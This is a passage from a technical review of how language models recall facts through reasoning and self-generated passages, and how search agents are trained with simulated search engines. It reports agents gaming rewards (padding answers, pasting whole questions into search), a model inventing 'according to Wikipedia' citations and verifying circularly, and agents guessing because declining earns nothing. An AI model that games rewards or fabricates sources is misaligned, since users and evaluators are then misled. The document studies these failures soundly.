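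A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating the phrase, so switching the model into its reasoning mode doesn't account for the whole effect. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. Its reasoning had only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. The repeated phrase also produced 2018, while the single phrase produced a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) and then declined.

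Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same questions, within two points of the filler. On a single attempt, most of the benefit seems to come from the extra computation. The researchers' evidence that the content of the reasoning matters comes from tests with many attempts per question, where filler of any length never matched real reasoning.

To test the content of the reasoning, the researchers had a second model extract the facts stated in each piece. They removed statements that repeated the question or gave away either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again with reasoning switched off and only this short list as context, a setup very close to generate-then-read. The facts clearly beat filler of the same length, even when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. With reasoning mode left on and the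 list in place of the original reasoning, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full reasoning, using far less text.

When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With filler, it named the seventh king. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named the tenth, Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The nine names neither state nor imply the answer, but they presumably resemble the training text that contained the tenth name. The list serves the same purpose as the Wikipedia extract in Calderon's storage test, except that the model wrote the list itself.

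In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short facts and add them to an incomplete set of retrieved ones. A separate model, which they did not train, then gave the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions was 24.4% without the added facts and 31.3% with them. Only the added text differed, so it caused the gain. This is weaker evidence that related facts act as a bridge, because the reward didn't stop the model from writing the answer as one of its facts. The training also rewarded correct answers, which put some outside information into the fact-writing model's weights.

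### Do false facts cause false answers?

Recalled facts, such as a list of kings, help only if the model gets them right. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 pieces of reasoning per question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every stated fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning with only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for reasoning with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

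A model probably produces both more false facts and more wrong answers on hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of reasoning with false facts against the success rate of reasoning without them, then fitted a line. The line should have a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

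This comparison shows only a correlation between false facts and wrong answers, though it is quite plausible that false facts mislead the model. The filler and fact-list experiments show cause because the researchers changed the text and kept the model and the question the same, but here nobody inserted a false fact. An earlier mistake could produce both the false facts and the wrong answer, for example if the model starts from the wrong person of the same name. Chance may also contribute, since some of the success rates rest on as few as ten attempts, and noise in the rates for clean reasoning flattens a fitted line even where false facts do no harm. The checker also had to mark a fact as incorrect if the search found no evidence for it, so some obscure truths may have counted as false.

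The researchers then calculated what would happen if a system kept only some of the reasoning and drew its answer from that:

| Reasoning kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that states facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose facts all passed the check | 31.3% | 59.8% |

More than half of the improvement on each set comes from keeping reasoning that states any facts at all, which requires no outside source. The last step adds 1.1 and 1.4 points using web searches. These bring in new evidence, so the equation at the start of this section no longer applies. A system that can run a search for every intermediate fact could also search for the answer directly.

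### Where a source page helps far more

If writing only gives a model access to what its weights already hold, the gains should run out as it writes more. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. When 14 models reasoned for longer on factual questions, accuracy hardly changed for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored almost the same after writing more than eight times as much reasoning. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the additional wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.

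Zhao and colleagues use the same argument from information theory to explain why accuracy stayed flat. Their explanation is incomplete because the argument sets an upper limit on accuracy without showing how far below that limit a model starts. Their results are about adding more reasoning, and they note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

*ListQA* looks like a more serious challenge to the idea that recall is the main problem. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, wrote 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular MTV award between 2010 and 2024. Their score, F1, penalises both missing and invented items. Without reasoning, the best model reached 36.5%. Three models took the test in all of these conditions:

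| Model | Question alone | With reasoning | With the source page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 37.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 36.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 18.7 | 80.5 |

Across all models tested, reasoning added 2.7 to 9.2 points and the source page added 34 to 65. The score also depends on list formatting, which got worse for Claude when it reasoned, but this doesn't explain its small gain. Claude still rose only from 40.2% to 43.2% on a looser measure based only on whether the correct items appear in the output.

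Part of the conflict with Calderon's results comes from different units. The 40–65% recovery rate is a share of the stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly. As a share of all facts, reasoning let the frontier models recall another 10–20%. That is still more than the gain of 2.7 to 9.2 points in *ListQA*, but the difference is much smaller than the recovery rate suggests.

The two datasets also use different kinds of facts. Calderon and colleagues took theirs from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and left out anything likely to change. *ListQA* takes its facts from table rows and deliberately favours the years 2017 to 2024. Many of those rows may never have been written as a sentence anywhere, and the most recent may be rare in the training data. Every model did better on *ListQA* questions about timeless facts than on those restricted to certain years, which fits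 this explanation.

The form of the answer also matters. A question about one bassist gives the model several names to work from, while a list question gives a property and asks for everything that has it, which is close to the reversed direction that models handle poorly. The harder lists also ask for details about each item, and one wrong detail makes the whole item wrong. If a model got each of three details right 80% of the time, independently, it would get only about half of the items fully right. List length matters less, because F1 gives partial credit, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that length had only a modest effect.

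They describe the bottleneck sometimes as missing knowledge and sometimes as a failure to retrieve knowledge from the weights. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, because a page that states the answer helps in both cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, the page added 50 points and reasoning added about 3, so anywhere from roughly 3 to 50 points of its shortfall could come from facts it had stored but failed to recall. Someone could narrow that range with Calderon's storage test, by showing the model each table up to a missing entry and asking it to fill the gap.

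## Can a model replace the search engine when search agents are trained?

A source page improves a model's answers far more than extra reasoning does, so developers train models to find such pages. A search agent is a language model that decides when to search, writes the queries, reads the results, and searches again if needed. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question, software scores the final answer, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This method doesn't require examples of good queries, but the agent has to run a great many queries to learn which ones work.

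### What the searches cost

For one pass through 30,000 questions, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, estimate

30,000 questions × 8 attempts × 3 searches = 720,000 searches

The repeated attempts are there because the training algorithm learns from the differences between them. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which most of the teams below use, each attempt at a question gets

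advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that question. Saving old search results doesn't help much, because the agent's queries change as it learns.

For ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues estimated that a smaller run of 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and 5 attempts at each question, would involve about 64,000 searches over 12 hours.

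| Source of the search results | Cost of the results |
| --- | --- |
| Google, through a paid service | $586.70 |
| Simulator with 14 billion parameters, on four GPUs | $70.80 |
| Simulator with 7 billion, on two GPUs | $35.40 |
| Simulator with 3 billion, on one GPU | $17.70 |

These are 2025 prices, and they leave out the GPUs that train the agent. The estimate assumes one search per attempt, but the agent searches twice in both of the paper's sample runs, so the Google bill is probably too low. The table also understates the simulator's cost, because it omits the cost of making the simulator, which was trained on real search results.

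The saving also depends heavily on the search provider. At Sun and colleagues' price of about 0.9 cents a search, the 720,000 searches would cost $6,600. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of those searches at "exceeding $500". If the true figure is close to $500, a search costs about 0.07 cents, and the Google results for Sun and colleagues' run would cost only about $45, less than using the largest simulator.

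### A simulator with the answer in its prompt

To build a simulator, Sun and colleagues:

1. had a language model answer questions with a real search engine, and saved its queries and the documents that came back;
2. had a model judge whether each document contained enough information to answer its query, and labelled it "useful" if so and "noisy" if not;
3. fine-tuned a model on these examples, so that it writes five documents of about 30 words each, useful or noisy on request.

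Fine-tuning mainly teaches the simulator to write in the style of a search results page. Agents trained on the 14-billion-parameter simulator averaged 34.5 when it was fine-tuned and 31.5 when it was not.

As the agent trains, the simulator returns noisy documents more and more often. At step i of m, the probability of noisy results is

pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ) · (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

where pₛ and pₑ are the probabilities at the start and the end, and b is 4. For a 7-billion-parameter agent, noise rises from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through, b^(1/2) is 2, so the fraction is 1/3 and the probability is still only 0.25. Most of the noise arrives in the second half, when the agent has learned how to search at all.

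The reward compares the words of the agent's answer with the words of the correct one:

reward = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the correct answer)

In early trials with exact match as the reward, agents wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match would give such answers zero, so the software presumably accepted any reply that contained the right answer. The word-overlap score penalizes padding. If the correct answer is "Tom Dumoulin", the reply "Tom Dumoulin or Geraint Thomas" scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 2), or 0.57.

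Sun and colleagues then compared 3-billion-parameter agents trained with search results from different sources. The scores are exact match, averaged over seven question sets.

| Search results during training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 8.82 |
| Simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.47 |
| Simulator, 7 billion | 33.53 |
| Simulator, 14 billion | 34.47 |
| Google | 32.81 |

The best simulator beat Google by 1.66 points. The whole lead could come from increasing the noise in the simulator's results during training, which a developer can't do with Google. When the simulator kept noise at 50% throughout, the same agent averaged 32.59, slightly below Google. Each setting has only one score, however, so it is hard to rule out chance.

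This kind of control can also teach an agent particular habits. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares an agent trained on simulated search with one trained on live search, using WideSearch, a test of collecting many items from the web. The simulator was designed to leave details out of its short result summaries, and its agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. The agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agent reached an item score of 50.3%, against 45.6% for the other agent, but it was only level or slightly ahead over the part of training that both runs covered.

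ZeroSearch puts the correct answer in the simulator's prompt, so the simulator can write a useful document about a fact that its weights don't hold. This is fair, since the training software needs the correct answer to compute the reward anyway. But the result doesn't show that a 14-billion-parameter model holds the information Google would have returned, because the crucial fact came from the answer key.

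The final test also switches the agent to real Google search. The 34.47 therefore measures how well the agent uses Google after training on a substitute, not how well it would do with no search engine.

The simulator's "useful" documents can also contain errors. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, one of them correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second but lists Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. An agent can practise on that document, answer "Tom Dumoulin" and earn the full reward. The mistake may hardly matter for learning how to write queries and read results, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who kept the document as a record of the race. Sun and colleagues also exclude the documents' text from the training signal, so the agent isn't trained to reproduce it. Doing so raised one agent's average score from 34.53 to 36.07.

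### One model writes the queries and the results

In SSRL (self-search reinforcement learning), Fan and colleagues removed the separate simulator, along with the answer in its prompt. The agent writes its own search results and may search several times before it answers. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, or 0.9 if the output doesn't follow the required layout. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if the output follows the layout and 0 otherwise. Outside information still enters through the reward, because the training questions have known answers, but nothing checks the search results the agent writes.

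With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), training was 5.53 times faster than with ZeroSearch. The trained model averaged 43.1 on six question sets without a search engine, up from 25.0 before training. ZeroSearch's best version of this model averaged 41.5 with Google. A model trained only to reason before answering reached 38.6, so much of the gain does not depend on the search format.

SSRL's lead over ZeroSearch is fragile because it comes from Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions, where SSRL scored 54.4 and ZeroSearch 40.3. Across the other five sets, ZeroSearch leads 41.8 to 40.9. The two Bamboogle scores don't seem to come from the same questions, since 40.3% fits 29 correct answers out of 72 and 54.4% fits 68 out of 125. Self-search also suits some models better than others. Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) averaged 30.2 with SSRL and 37.5 with ZeroSearch and Google.

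The model has to keep learning while it writes its own search results. When Fan and colleagues instead used a frozen copy from the start of training to write the results, Llama 3.1's average score fell from 43.1 to 22.4. Like Sun and colleagues, they exclude the results from the training signal. But the same weights produce the queries, the results and the answer, so training presumably changes how the model writes all three.

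A correct answer is weak evidence that the search results behind it are reliable, as two sample runs show. Asked who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*, the model wrote that it was Barbara Windsor "according to Wikipedia" and "according to IMDb", though it had opened neither site. It then noted that it should verify this, wrote a second query, and generated the same two attributions again. This is circular verification, but the answer would be graded as correct because the answer key also has Barbara Windsor. In another run, the model had to say whether Dictyosperma and Huernia are both genera. It correctly answered "yes", but placed Dictyosperma, a palm, in the asparagus family. Rewarding the final answer can therefore reinforce false statements that the model generated before it.

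Because self-search uses the same layout as ordinary search agents, Fan and colleagues could replace the results the model wrote with real search results after training. They replaced at most one, at most three, or all of them.

| Model | No real search | At most one | At most three | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
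| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Real search helped three of the four models, including Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which gained almost 18 points, but Llama 3.1 got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that real results differ too much from the ones Llama had learned to write for itself, which tend to be short and state the answer outright. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why three real results hurt Llama more than replacing all of its own results with real ones.

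Even Llama 3.1 needed real search for obscure facts. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, it scored 7.0 alone and 35.0 with real search results. The smaller Llama went from 4.5 to 45.5. The six question sets in the main comparison evidently cover facts that a model is much more likely to have stored.

An agent that could tell which questions need a real search would save money without losing much accuracy. Fan and colleagues tried to predict this from the model's uncertainty as it writes a query, measured as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favours one. If entropy rises during the query, the system runs a real search. Otherwise, the model writes the results itself. The first query always goes to the real engine because, for three of the four models, good results matter most on that query.

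This cut the average number of searches by 21% to 42%. Scores rose slightly for two models and fell by 0.6 points for a third, but Qwen 2.5 7B's score dropped from 46.8 to 43.4. The search counts include the model's simulated searches as well as real ones, so they don't show how much was saved in search fees. Low entropy also means only that the model generated its query with little uncertainty, which may happen just as easily when what it has learned about the subject is wrong.

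### Having an answer and picking it out

Before any training, Fan and colleagues measured how often self-search could find the right answer if the model had many attempts. For each question, they drew K samples, counted the C correct ones, and computed the chance that a random choice of k samples would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (K−C choose k) / (K choose k)

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters averaged 87.2% over the Bamboogle questions with 1,024 attempts, compared with about 35% with one. On TriviaQA, with the same number of attempts, it averaged 81.2% and the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 81.4%.

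These figures can be mistaken for a measure of what the model knows. Suppose each attempt at a question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. The question would usually count as passed, even though the model gets it wrong 99.9% of the time.

Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. When asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, a model described Derrickson as Canadian in one sample run and answered "no". In another, it described both men as American and answered "yes", which is correct. A thousand attempts would almost certainly include both answers, so the model would pass.

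Outside a benchmark, someone has to choose one of the attempts without the answer key. Majority voting, which the recitation method also uses, produced only small gains as Fan and colleagues added more attempts. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and extra samples then only make the wrong choice more certain. The right answer is often among the outputs, but counting how often each answer appears doesn't identify it. The high score at 1,024 attempts therefore assumes a perfect judge that picks the right answer whenever it appears.

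### Training a model on its own votes

Fan and colleagues also tried training without an answer key, using an existing method, TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning). The model writes 32 attempts at a question, the most common answer counts as correct, and attempts with that answer earn the reward.

| Model | SSRL with known answers | Trained on its own votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 35.2 | 56.1 |
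| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 26.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 30.2 | 48.4 |

The 21-point gain may not come from agreement alone, because the models in the two columns were trained on different data. The ordinary SSRL models trained on the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For the voting version, Fan and colleagues name the benchmarks themselves as the data and say they applied the method to "the combined benchmarks". Their appendix lists training settings but no separate set of training questions. The voting models therefore seem to have trained on the same questions they were tested on, though without the answers. The appendix also says that training stopped "when the performance converges". If that refers to the test score, the correct answers also influenced when training stopped.

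Training on the test questions can raise a model's accuracy even without the answers, because it makes the model more consistent on those questions. Suppose a model answers the question about Zeus's city with Olympia, the correct answer, 60% of the time and Athens 40%. Rewarding agreement pushes it towards always answering Olympia, which raises its accuracy from 60% to 100%. If the percentages were reversed, the same training would lower its accuracy from 40% to zero. The reward is the same in both cases, so a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that its answer is correct. This training raises the average score when the most common answer is right often enough, but it also makes some errors permanent.

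That mechanism doesn't easily explain a gain this large. Before training, voting barely beat single attempts, so the votes should have been a poor training signal, at least at first. The untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama needed about 512 attempts per question to produce at least one right answer 57% of the time. After training, it was right 56% of the time with a single attempt. It also scored well above the larger Llama, which is odd if the improvement came from facts in the weights. Gains can build on each other because later votes come from an improved model, but conclusions about learning in general would require a test on new questions.

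The vote-trained models also became worse at using outside evidence. With real search, the smaller Llama's score fell from 56.1 to 54.5, whereas the version trained on known answers gained almost seven points. Fan and colleagues found that the vote-trained models relied too much on their internal knowledge, used a single query in almost all their attempts, and tended to choose a candidate answer before checking it. Their training also collapsed more often.

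### Invented worlds with checkable answers

If a simulator writes documents about the real world, someone has to check their accuracy. Two designs from 2026 avoid this by using an invented world.

For SearchGym, Zhang and colleagues had a program create about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations and the relationships between them. A language model then wrote a web page for each one, and the agent searched these pages with an ordinary retriever. The correct answers come from the program's list of relationships. The agent can't have seen any of these facts in its original training, so it has to search.

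To make sure that a search can uncover each link, the system writes 15 queries for it and keeps the link only if at least five find the right page. This test doesn't check whether the language model stated the link correctly on that page, so the claim that every question is "strictly solvable" still depends partly on the model writing accurately. The system then makes about 41,000 questions from the remaining links, with up to 12 steps per question.

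Zhang and colleagues then tested their SearchGym agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, on the live web. On GAIA, a set of research tasks, it scored 42.7%, against 38.8% for ASearcher, a similar agent trained on the live web. The difference was four questions out of 103. On xbench-DeepSearch, it scored 49% to ASearcher's 32%, though a version of ASearcher trained on local documents reached 43%. The SearchGym agent also ran fewer searches (3.7 per question instead of 5.9) and opened more pages.

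SearchGym describes ZeroSearch as often insufficient for questions that need many steps. On seven standard question sets, the SearchGym agent averaged 58.6 and the corresponding ZeroSearch agent 39.9. The two agents also trained on different questions, so the gap doesn't show how much ZeroSearch's simulated documents contributed to it. The result depended on the starting model too, since the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model averaged only 46.5 after SearchGym training.

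In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) constructed articles, questions and answers without a language model. Fixed rules generate fictional people with relatives, friends and hobbies, and templates turn each person's details into an article. A question might ask for the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice. A program in Prolog, a logic programming language, follows the links and returns the exact answer. Making more questions this way takes almost no resources.

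They trained four small models on about 55,000 such questions and, for comparison, on 55,000 real ones from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Real questions worked better for tests built on the same 2018 Wikipedia, where the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 averaged 56.7 after training on real questions and 52.2 after training on fictional ones. On tests built from newer Wikipedia pages, the advantage of real questions shrank for all four models, and the two Qwen models did better after training on fictional questions.

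SynthWorlds tests models on two versions of the same questions, one with real names and one with invented names. A model that only searches should do equally well on both, while a model that also draws on memory should do better with the real names. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 8 points higher with the real names. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, and training on fictional questions closed it. An agent trained on real questions can earn rewards for facts it already remembers, so it learns partly to rely on memory.

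Exact answers don't prevent every shortcut. Kabra and colleagues tried to make the questions harder by adding conditions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading". But a rare hobby was enough to bring up the right page, so the agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

### Generated documents tied to reference texts

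A simulator can also stay consistent with real-world facts if it writes from a trusted text. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) presents one for testing agents that are already trained. For each query, a language model writes a single document, and the researchers control whether it looks trustworthy, is relevant, and is factually correct. Correct documents draw on the Wikipedia paragraphs or other evidence supplied with the question. For incorrect documents, the researchers prompt the model to make severe factual errors. Like ZeroSearch's simulator, the model receives the full question, but it is instructed to address only the current query and withhold anything that would help with the rest of the question.

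The reference text doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a check of 50 documents, human annotators judged supposedly correct documents to be non-factual in 13 of 69 annotations, though some of these documents may have been only partly wrong. The reference text did at least give the annotators something to compare each document with.

Rousseau and colleagues ran 12 systems on 400 questions. When every document was false, a GPT-5-mini agent still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system scored at least 10%. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are much harder to answer from memory, scores fell almost to zero. A good HotpotQA score therefore partly reflects what the model remembers, and they recommend always reporting the model's score with no documents. This advice also applies to the averages for ZeroSearch and SSRL, since both averages include HotpotQA.

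Agents trained by reinforcement learning were often poor at recognising bad results. Search-R1, trained with rewards for correct final answers, was right 78–80% of the time whether its documents came from respectable-looking sites or obvious junk sites. When all the documents were irrelevant, its share of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The GPT-5 agents more often declined to answer or kept searching until they ran out of attempts.

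The reward may be partly to blame. In ZeroSearch and SearchGym, "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong guess, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. Rousseau and colleagues propose a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 − ρ for declining to answer or running out of searches, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that are trustworthy, relevant and factual. Declining therefore earns full credit when all the documents are irrelevant and nothing when they are all good. Averaged over the three kinds of complete failure, Search-R1 scored 0.37 on this measure and the cheapest GPT-5-nano agent 0.83, though the two gave nearly the same number of correct answers. Rousseau and colleagues suggest the score as a starting point for training, where using a simulator has the advantage that ρ is known, but so far they have used it only for testing.

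## What happens when the generated passage is wrong?

A prompt that requests a background passage doesn't give the model the option of writing none, so the model is in much the same position as a search agent that earns nothing for "I don't know" and might as well guess. The GenRead passage that misidentifies the districts east of the Jordan River as the West Bank is fluent and on topic, and its style gives no sign of the mistake.

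### Where false statements come from

Often the model doesn't have the fact. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which one of three models committed to a wrong fact on an obscure question. When they asked the same model for that fact on its own, in one sentence, only 2 of the 111 answers were right. They conclude that the errors came from missing knowledge. That is likely for many of the errors, but the test doesn't quite show it, because Calderon and colleagues found that a model can fail a plain question about a fact and still supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. Sadi and colleagues didn't try that.

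Errors are more common on specialised subjects. In a companion evaluation of five open-weight models, Sadi and colleagues found that the models incorrectly answered 65.5% of questions from niche domains and 43.3% of general ones. Of the wrong answers, 77.4% contained no hedge, so readers can't rely on hedging to spot errors.

Facts also go out of date after training ends, and the model can't notice the change unless someone shows it a newer document.

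None of this would matter much if models declined to answer whenever they lacked the fact. How often they decline varies enormously. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the definition is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

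The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partly correctly or not at all.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

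The 59% covers only the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that Astra gets most facts wrong. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. If Astra answered 65% of the questions correctly (an assumed figure, a little below October's best score of 68%), its wrong answers would make up 0.59 × 35%, or about 21% of the total. Each model's rate also covers different questions, since a more accurate model has only the harder ones left.

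Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits that description, Carbon was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on under 5%. On the same assumption, Opus was right on about 65% and wrong on about 17%, nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

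A low rate on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to writing passages. The benchmark lets a model decline to answer, whereas a GenRead prompt calls for a whole document, which will contain many facts that the question didn't require. A model that would decline to name a city might still write three paragraphs about one. Scoring by exact match doesn't discourage guessing, and neither do the rewards for search agents.

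### One error and the claims that follow it

After stating a wrong fact, the model usually goes on to add dates, places and consequences, and everything it writes depends on what it has already written. Earlier research had found that models support an early wrong answer with further claims that they reject when asked about them separately. Sadi and colleagues tested this in an experiment with two controls.

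The researchers put 200 questions from SimpleQA to GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and a smaller model, ALLaM-2-7B. They kept the 111 answers, described above, that stated a wrong fact and then based at least one more claim on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, replaced that fact with the correct one, and had the model continue from there. In a second version, they replaced it with a different wrong fact. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, counted the later claims that a reference contradicted or failed to support.

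When the correct fact replaced the wrong one, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of failing claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. Substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, which rules out the explanation that the model knew better and was misled by its own first error. In the 97 cases where the model continued after both replacements, 45.4% of the answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference well within chance. The continuations were about as long as the originals, so shorter text doesn't explain the drop in errors.

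Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations that their study design can't distinguish. Any replacement might stop the model from elaborating on the original error. Or the model might make the later errors independently of the first, and they happen to be less frequent after a new opening.

How the answers were selected probably affects the result too. The sample includes only answers that had already built on a wrong fact, so nearly all of them contained later errors. A fresh continuation would tend to have an error rate closer to the model's usual one, whatever replaced the fact. Generating new continuations from the same wrong fact, slightly reworded, would show how much of the fall in later errors comes from this selection. The sample is also skewed towards one model, ALLaM-2-7B, which produced 72 of the 111 answers.

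For generate-then-read, the 48.1% is more informative than the fall, because it shows that almost half of the continuations went wrong even after the researchers supplied the right answer. A passage can therefore contain both the right answer and false details, like the ZeroSearch document that gave the right place for Tom Dumoulin but the wrong one for Geraint Thomas. The model also won't necessarily catch such errors as it writes, and it corrected itself in none of the 111 original answers.

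*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) proposes that a single true fact can make a model more confident in a false chain of reasoning. The experiment used 160 questions from MuSiQue that each require three linked facts. For example, to name the mayor of a film director's home town, a model must identify the director, then the town, then the mayor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question from retrieved passages, with none, one, two or all three of the linking facts added to the prompt.

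Lathkar then measured how well confident wording predicted which questions a more elaborate retrieval method answered better than the ordinary one. A score of 0.5 means the wording predicts no better than chance. A higher score means the model's wording is more confident on the questions where its answer is more likely to need replacing.

| True facts added | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.613 |
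| One | 0.656 |
| Two | 0.595 |
| Three | 0.536 |

The case for anchoring depends heavily on the rise from 0.613 to 0.656. With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the rise is about as large as the expected noise in either score, though using the same questions each time makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The reported significance tests compare each score with 0.5, not with the other scores. The score fell from 0.682 to 0.676 on two-step questions and from 0.672 to 0.649 on four-step ones. Lathkar nonetheless describes a weaker spike at four steps and derives a general law from the pattern. In a repeat with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), one fact didn't raise the score at all.

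A deeper problem is that the measure doesn't count wrong answers. Lathkar fixed the list of questions that needed better retrieval and didn't update it as facts were added. If an added fact lets the model answer one of those questions correctly, in confident words, the score rises exactly as it would if the model had become confidently wrong.

A separate test sampled three answers per question from GPT-4o and measured how much they agreed. Adding one fact raised agreement by 0.027 on the questions that needed better retrieval and by 0.003 on the others (p = 0.069). This result fits the idea but relies on the same list. A true opening sentence quite plausibly makes a model fill in the rest more confidently than it should, but establishing this would require counting the confident wrong answers with and without the true fact.

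### When the two passages disagree

Many systems also give the reader a retrieved passage, which could correct a mistake in the generated one. GenRead's trained reader scored best when it had both kinds of passage. But the average score can rise even if, on many questions, the reader had the right passage and used the wrong one.

Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, set out to isolate those questions, using models that were current in 2023. They built their test sets like this:

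1. For each question in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they took the top Wikipedia passage from a retriever called Contriever and had the model write a passage of its own with GenRead's method.
2. They asked the model to answer from each passage alone.
3. They kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in the passage it was based on, so that the answer probably came from there and not from the model's memory.
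4. Of these, they kept the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

Tan and colleagues then gave the model both passages, in random order, and asked again. Length could have distorted the comparison, because models wrote more than 250 words when given no limit, while the retrieved passages had about 100. The researchers therefore put a length limit in the writing prompt, which brought the average difference in length below 3%.

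For every question in these sets, one of the two passages had led the model to the right answer, so a reader that could tell good passages from bad ones would score 100%. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91.34% of questions correctly when only its own passage was right and 17.69% when only the retrieved one was. On TriviaQA, the figures were 94.57% and 19.09%.

Those numbers look like a serious failure, but one needs the base rates to judge them. GPT-4's own passage was the right one in 1,120 of the Natural Questions conflicts and the retrieved passage in 763. A reader that always followed the generated passage would score

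1,120 / (1,120 + 763) = 59.5%

and GPT-4 actually scored

(0.9134 × 1,120 + 0.1769 × 763) / 1,883 = (1,023 + 135) / 1,883 = 61.5%

The same calculation for the other models gives this:

| Model, on Natural Questions | Only its own passage right | Only the retrieved one right | All conflicts | If it always followed its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 91.34% | 17.69% | 61.5% | 59.5% |
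| GPT-3.5 | 91.85% | 14.94% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 90.22% | 18.64% | 55.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.77% | 21.51% | 46.5% | 50.7% |

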